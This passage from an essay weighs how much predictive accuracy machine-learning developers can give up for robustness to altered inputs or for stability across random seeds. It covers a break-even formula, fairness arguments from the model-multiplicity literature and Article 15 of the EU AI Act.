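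A low premium does not justify a rule that protects poorly. Anscombe calls a rule with a 2 percent premium "utterly useless and absurd" when there are only three readings and the standard deviation is unknown. The rule drops an extreme reading only if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the one on the other side. A reading that was wrong by 79 standard deviations would have an even chance of being kept.

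Anscombe also thought that a householder who knows that fires happen needn't worry much about how often, provided the premium is moderate and the protection good. *VanillaBench* makes the same comparison for image classifiers, suggesting that a 2-point loss of accuracy may be an acceptable premium but a 10-point loss may make a model unusable. But the premiums for robust classifiers are far above Anscombe's, which were a few percent at most. The most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4 percent of unaltered images, nearly 13 times the 0.5 percent that the best standard model mislabels. With a premium that large, it matters a great deal how often inputs will be altered.

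### The break-even share

Suppose a share q of the inputs that a model will receive are altered. Compared with a standard model, a robust one is D percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs and G points more accurate on altered ones. Switching to the robust model loses D points on a share 1 − q of the inputs and gains G points on the rest, so it raises overall accuracy if

q × G > (1 − q) × D, which is the same as q > D/(D + G)

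For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, D is 5.9. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, G is the robust model's accuracy under attack, 75.28. The break-even share is then 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or 7.3 percent.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an altered input is k times as harmful as one on an unaltered input, the break-even share of altered inputs becomes D/(D + k × G). With k = 10, perhaps because a fooled classifier lets an intruder into a building, that share falls to 0.8 percent.

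These figures come from the best robust model on an easy set of images. For the average robust ImageNet model, D is 8.5 compared with a standard network of the same architecture, and G is at most 46.7, so the break-even share is at least 15 percent if all errors are weighted equally. A stronger attack would reduce G and raise the break-even share further.

The same formula can help a developer choose the weight on stability if she applies it to each increase. In the experiments with TRADES on ResNet-18, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised accuracy under attack by 11.18, which is worthwhile if more than 14 percent of inputs are altered. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.10 points and raised accuracy under attack by 0.97, which is worthwhile only above 68 percent. A developer who expects attacks on 40 percent of inputs should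 stop at a weight of 2, because the next increase is worthwhile only above 49 percent.

Sometimes no share is large enough to justify giving up predictive fit. G was negative against the weak LBFGS attack for raising the larger TRADES network's weight from 1 to 6, so a developer who expected only attacks of that kind would have given up predictive fit and ended up with less protection.

### When the share is unknown or an adversary chooses it

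Developers rarely know the share q. A developer who knows only that it lies between zero and some maximum could choose the model with the smaller worst-case regret, where regret is the number of points by which the chosen model falls short of the better one. For the CIFAR-10 models above, the robust model's regret peaks at 5.9 points, when nobody alters anything. The standard model's regret is greatest at the maximum share, and it exceeds 5.9 points when that maximum is above 2D/(D + G), or 14.5 percent. By this criterion, the developer should keep the standard model if she can rule out a share that high.

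An adversary makes the choice harder because q then depends on which model is in use. Suppose attackers alter 10 percent of the inputs while the standard model is running, but lose interest and alter only 1 percent once the robust model replaces it. Overall accuracy is about 89.6 percent with the standard model and 93.4 percent with the robust one. A developer who measured q after switching would find 1 percent, well below the 7.3 percent threshold, and wrongly conclude that the robust model wasn't worth the predictive fit it gave up.

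Attackers may also try more than once. The most robust model still mislabels about a quarter of attacked images. An intruder who needs only one success and can try ten different images has about a 94 percent chance of getting in, assuming the attempts are independent. The standard model would let the intruder in at the first attempt, so the robust one still delays the attack and gives guards a better chance to notice it. But the 75-point gain in average accuracy greatly overstates the protection against repeated attempts.

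A worst-case rule doesn't require an estimate of q. The developer assumes that an adversary alters every input, and so picks the model with the highest robust accuracy. This makes sense if an adversary does control all the inputs. Otherwise it can sacrifice too much clean accuracy, which the rule ignores. A developer who followed it would accept a 30-point loss of clean accuracy for one extra point of robust accuracy.

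An adversary often controls only some of the inputs. Spammers can reword their own messages to get past an email filter, but not anyone else's. It is reasonable to assume the worst about spam, but the filter then loses accuracy by wrongly blocking ordinary messages. A common compromise is to set a minimum robust accuracy and then maximise clean accuracy, as the parameter search in MixedNUTS does. The developer still has to choose the minimum, and should consider the harm errors would do and any rough estimate of q.

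### Reasons for stability across starting values

The break-even formula gives a very different result for starting values. Attackers don't normally choose a model's seed, though the statistician who reran the drug trial did something similar. Replacing one refit with another that is equally accurate does not change the expected number of errors, so G is zero and the break-even share is 100 percent. A developer who cares only about accuracy should therefore give up no fit for agreement between runs.

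Developers can often improve stability without giving up predictive fit, because averaging several runs usually makes the results more consistent without reducing fit. They may have to consider giving up some fit when training or running several models is too expensive, or when an averaged model still changes too much. That choice then needs one of the following justifications.

Giving up some predictive fit can be defensible when a researcher is comparing training methods, because she has to distinguish a new method's effect from variation between seeds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs about 16 × s² runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation of accuracy in points. The larger BERT model in Jordan's experiments had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, so she would need about 79 runs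 of each. If a more stable way of training halved the standard deviation, 20 would be enough. That reduction might justify losing half a point of accuracy in both methods, although the better method under stable training might not be the better one under ordinary training.

Giving up some fit can also be defensible when people have to audit the model's output. Suppose a hospital's staff have checked a model's labels for 10,000 patients and then have to retrain it. They would have to review 1,000 cases again if retraining changed 10 percent of the labels, but only 200 if it changed 2 percent. A small loss of fit may be less of a burden to the hospital than the 800 extra reviews.

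The third justification is that chance shouldn't decide a person's case. Refitting a model can reverse a prediction about someone's health or likelihood of reoffending while hardly changing the model's accuracy, so the error rate doesn't capture this problem.

### Is it wrong to decide a case by chance?

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem in itself. One of their examples is a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. An applicant rejected this way can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman are concerned about the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, being used in many places, because this can arbitrarily exclude one person from a wide range of opportunities.

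On this view, making models agree can do harm. Suppose ten employers use the same data and training procedure, and 70 percent of refits would reject a particular applicant. If each employer trains a model with its own seed, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If all ten share one model from a single run, the chance is 70 percent. If they share a majority vote of many runs, it is almost 100 percent. The vote makes her outcome stable, but it leaves her almost no chance of being accepted anywhere. An applicant whom only 30 percent of refits would reject is almost certain to be accepted everywhere under the vote.

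Creel and Hellman's argument therefore gives a single employer little reason to give up fit for agreement between runs. The argument applies less well to parole, because a prisoner can't apply to another parole board. She may also feel that she is owed a reason for the decision, which a random seed doesn't provide. A consistent model wouldn't necessarily provide one either, since a program that rejected everyone without purple shoelaces would be consistent.

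Choosing by chance can be acceptable when more people qualify than there are places. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 equally qualified applicants, and predictive fit gives no reason to prefer one selection over another. An open lottery would give each applicant a 40 percent chance, whereas training a model with a randomly chosen seed might give one applicant a 90 percent chance and another 10 percent without anyone knowing. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the possible allocations in this way and argue that sets of equally good models may not bring the fairer decisions some researchers have expected.

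### Choosing among equally accurate models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe having many equally accurate models as an opportunity. A developer can require the highest accuracy and still choose among the models that reach it by another standard, such as fairness or stability. The premium and the break-even share are then both zero.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 copies of BiT, whose accuracy on images with altered contrast averaged 46.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve is typically about two standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best copy should give about 50 percent accuracy on these images, with almost no loss on unaltered ones. The developer has to train 30 networks to get this, and the best copy for altered contrast may be mediocre on pixelated images. Choosing the best copy also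 leaves the training procedure just as sensitive to its starting values, since the method works only because the copies differ.

*Model Multiplicity* also argues that the existence of equally accurate models can make a decision harder to justify. A lender can defend rejecting a loan application by saying that any other model would make more mistakes overall. That defence fails if an equally accurate model would have accepted the application, and the lender then needs another reason for its choice. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, consider what equally accurate models mean for discrimination law, and reject the common assumption that a less discriminatory model must be less accurate.

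Sokol (2022), in *Ethical and Fairness Implications of Model Multiplicity*, is less optimistic, finding that reducing the unfairness of conflicting predictions by technical means alone worsens some measures of predictive performance. The two positions are compatible because they concern different remedies. Picking one of several equally accurate models does not reduce accuracy, but anyone who would have fared better under another model can still complain. Satisfying all of these people requires changing the predictions. The lowest-risk rule for Catalan prisoners did this and missed more reoffenders.

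### Stability as a principle

The statistician Bin Yu has made the most general case for stability. In *Stability* (2013), she argued that a statistical conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and the method of analysis, because otherwise it may be an accident of one sample or one analyst's choices. In *Veridical Data Science* (2020), she and Karl Kumbier made stability one of three principles, alongside predictability and computability. The analyst first discards models that predict poorly, then varies the data, the algorithm and judgement calls such as how to clean the data, and reports how much the results change across the remaining models. The analyst can also vary the starting values.

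Yu's 2013 paper also includes a method that trades a little fit for stability. The lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute values of the weights, needs a penalty strength, which analysts usually choose by cross-validation. They leave out each part of the data in turn and pick the strength that best predicts the omitted parts. Yu's method also measures how much the predictions vary between these fits. It chooses a penalty at least as strong as the usual one, where this variation is low relative to the size of the predictions. The resulting model typically has fewer inputs and predicts almost as well. Someone studying which features of a film make a brain region respond may prefer this model, because a feature that appears in only half of the fits is weak evidence about the brain. This advantage matters much less to someone who only wants predictions.

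A stable model can be consistently wrong. Yu's order of work partly guards against this, since a useless constant prediction fails the first check. But this check uses data from one source, and the skin lesion network that relied on ink marks would have passed it with any random seed.

Stability under altered inputs can also be a fault, because some changes to an input should change the answer, and a model can be stable by ignoring them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) with networks that can run backwards, from their internal signals to an image. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining signals of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one to a person, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first. Standard training allows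 this because it doesn't push a network to use more clues than it needs to label the training images.

Training for robustness can make a classifier more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits, within the usual limits on perturbation size, until people saw a different digit. Some robust classifiers kept the old label, and for certain images a robustness certificate guaranteed that they would, even though that label was now wrong.

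Yang and colleagues found that the closest training digits from different classes were 0.74 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.4, someone could alter both digits into the same image, so no classifier could label both correctly. With a budget of 0.1, no two training digits from different classes could be altered into the same image.

Excessive invariance also raises the break-even share. Suppose a fifth of the altered inputs belong to a new class, and the robust model assigns the old label to all of them. If the standard model misclassifies every altered input, as before, G falls from 75.28 to about 60 and the break-even share rises from 7.3 to 8.9 percent. If the standard model classifies some of the new-class inputs correctly, the break-even share is higher still. The developer should therefore check that the perturbation budget contains only harmless changes before counting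 stability within it as a benefit.

### Evidence or values

Philosophers distinguish epistemic reasons, which concern truth and accuracy, from non-epistemic ones, such as fairness, cost or safety. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) argues that predictive accuracy alone can never justify preferring one theory to another. If she is right, giving up some predictive fit needs no special justification.

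Dotan's argument relies on a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a model has to label three new photographs, each of a frog or a truck, and we assume nothing about how the correct answers relate to past data. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight count equally, every model gets an average of 1.5 photographs right. Dotan concludes that we can't prefer any model for its accuracy unless we add assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are the natural way to choose among them.

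Rushing replied in 2022 that giving every possibility equal weight is itself an assumption and leads to contradictions. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre. Spreading the probability evenly over side lengths gives one half. For the same cubes, spreading it evenly over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimetres, gives one quarter, and spreading it over volume gives one eighth. We could avoid the contradiction by declaring one description correct, but that would be an assumption, and the theorem's conclusion depends on making none.

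Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, agrees that equal weighting begs the question, because it in effect assumes that the world has no patterns to learn. But he points out that Dotan needs only the weaker, true claim that data never determine a model without further assumptions. He disagrees with her about where those assumptions come from, since developers can have epistemic reasons for them, based on what they believe about the subject. For example, an early network for reading handwritten postcodes searched for the same small shapes everywhere in an image, because a stroke that helps to identify a digit in one corner is likely to help in another.

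Sterkenburg also finds choices in the same network that the evidence didn't determine. Its developers used squared error because their algorithm couldn't minimise the number of mistakes directly. They drew the starting weights at random from a range suited to the network's internal units, but other ranges might have been just as good. He concludes that both epistemic and non-epistemic reasons influence the design of learning algorithms, and that calling everything a value judgement hides the difference between them.

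His position fits the break-even formula best. D and G are measurements, and q is a forecast that events can prove wrong. The cost ratio k is a value judgement about whose errors matter more, and no experiment can determine it. The perturbation budget involves both kinds of reason, because the developer has to judge which changes leave the answer the same and which are worth defending against. For starting values, experiments can measure how much fit is lost to reach a given level of agreement, but they can't determine how much a prisoner's interest in consistent treatment matters.

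Some comparisons require no value judgement. TRADES with a weight of 1 beat the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues on both measures, so it was the better choice for every q and k. Buchholz makes a related point about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and disputes the common view that only non-epistemic values can settle it.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Developers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

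The article also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Under the article, backup systems are one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

Article 15 sets no numerical minimum for accuracy or robustness and no rate for trading one against the other. A developer who gives up 6 points of clean accuracy for protection against attacks could argue that the resulting levels of accuracy and robustness are appropriate to the system's purpose, and so could one who keeps the points because attacks are unlikely. Either would have a stronger case with measurements of D and G and a reasoned estimate of q.

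The article is less clear about starting values, since it doesn't mention random seeds or refitting. A model trained once and never changed can perform consistently throughout its life even if another seed would have produced different decisions. The duty of consistency might apply more strongly to a regularly retrained system, but the text refers to consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a system can maintain even if retraining changes its predictions about particular people.

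These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.
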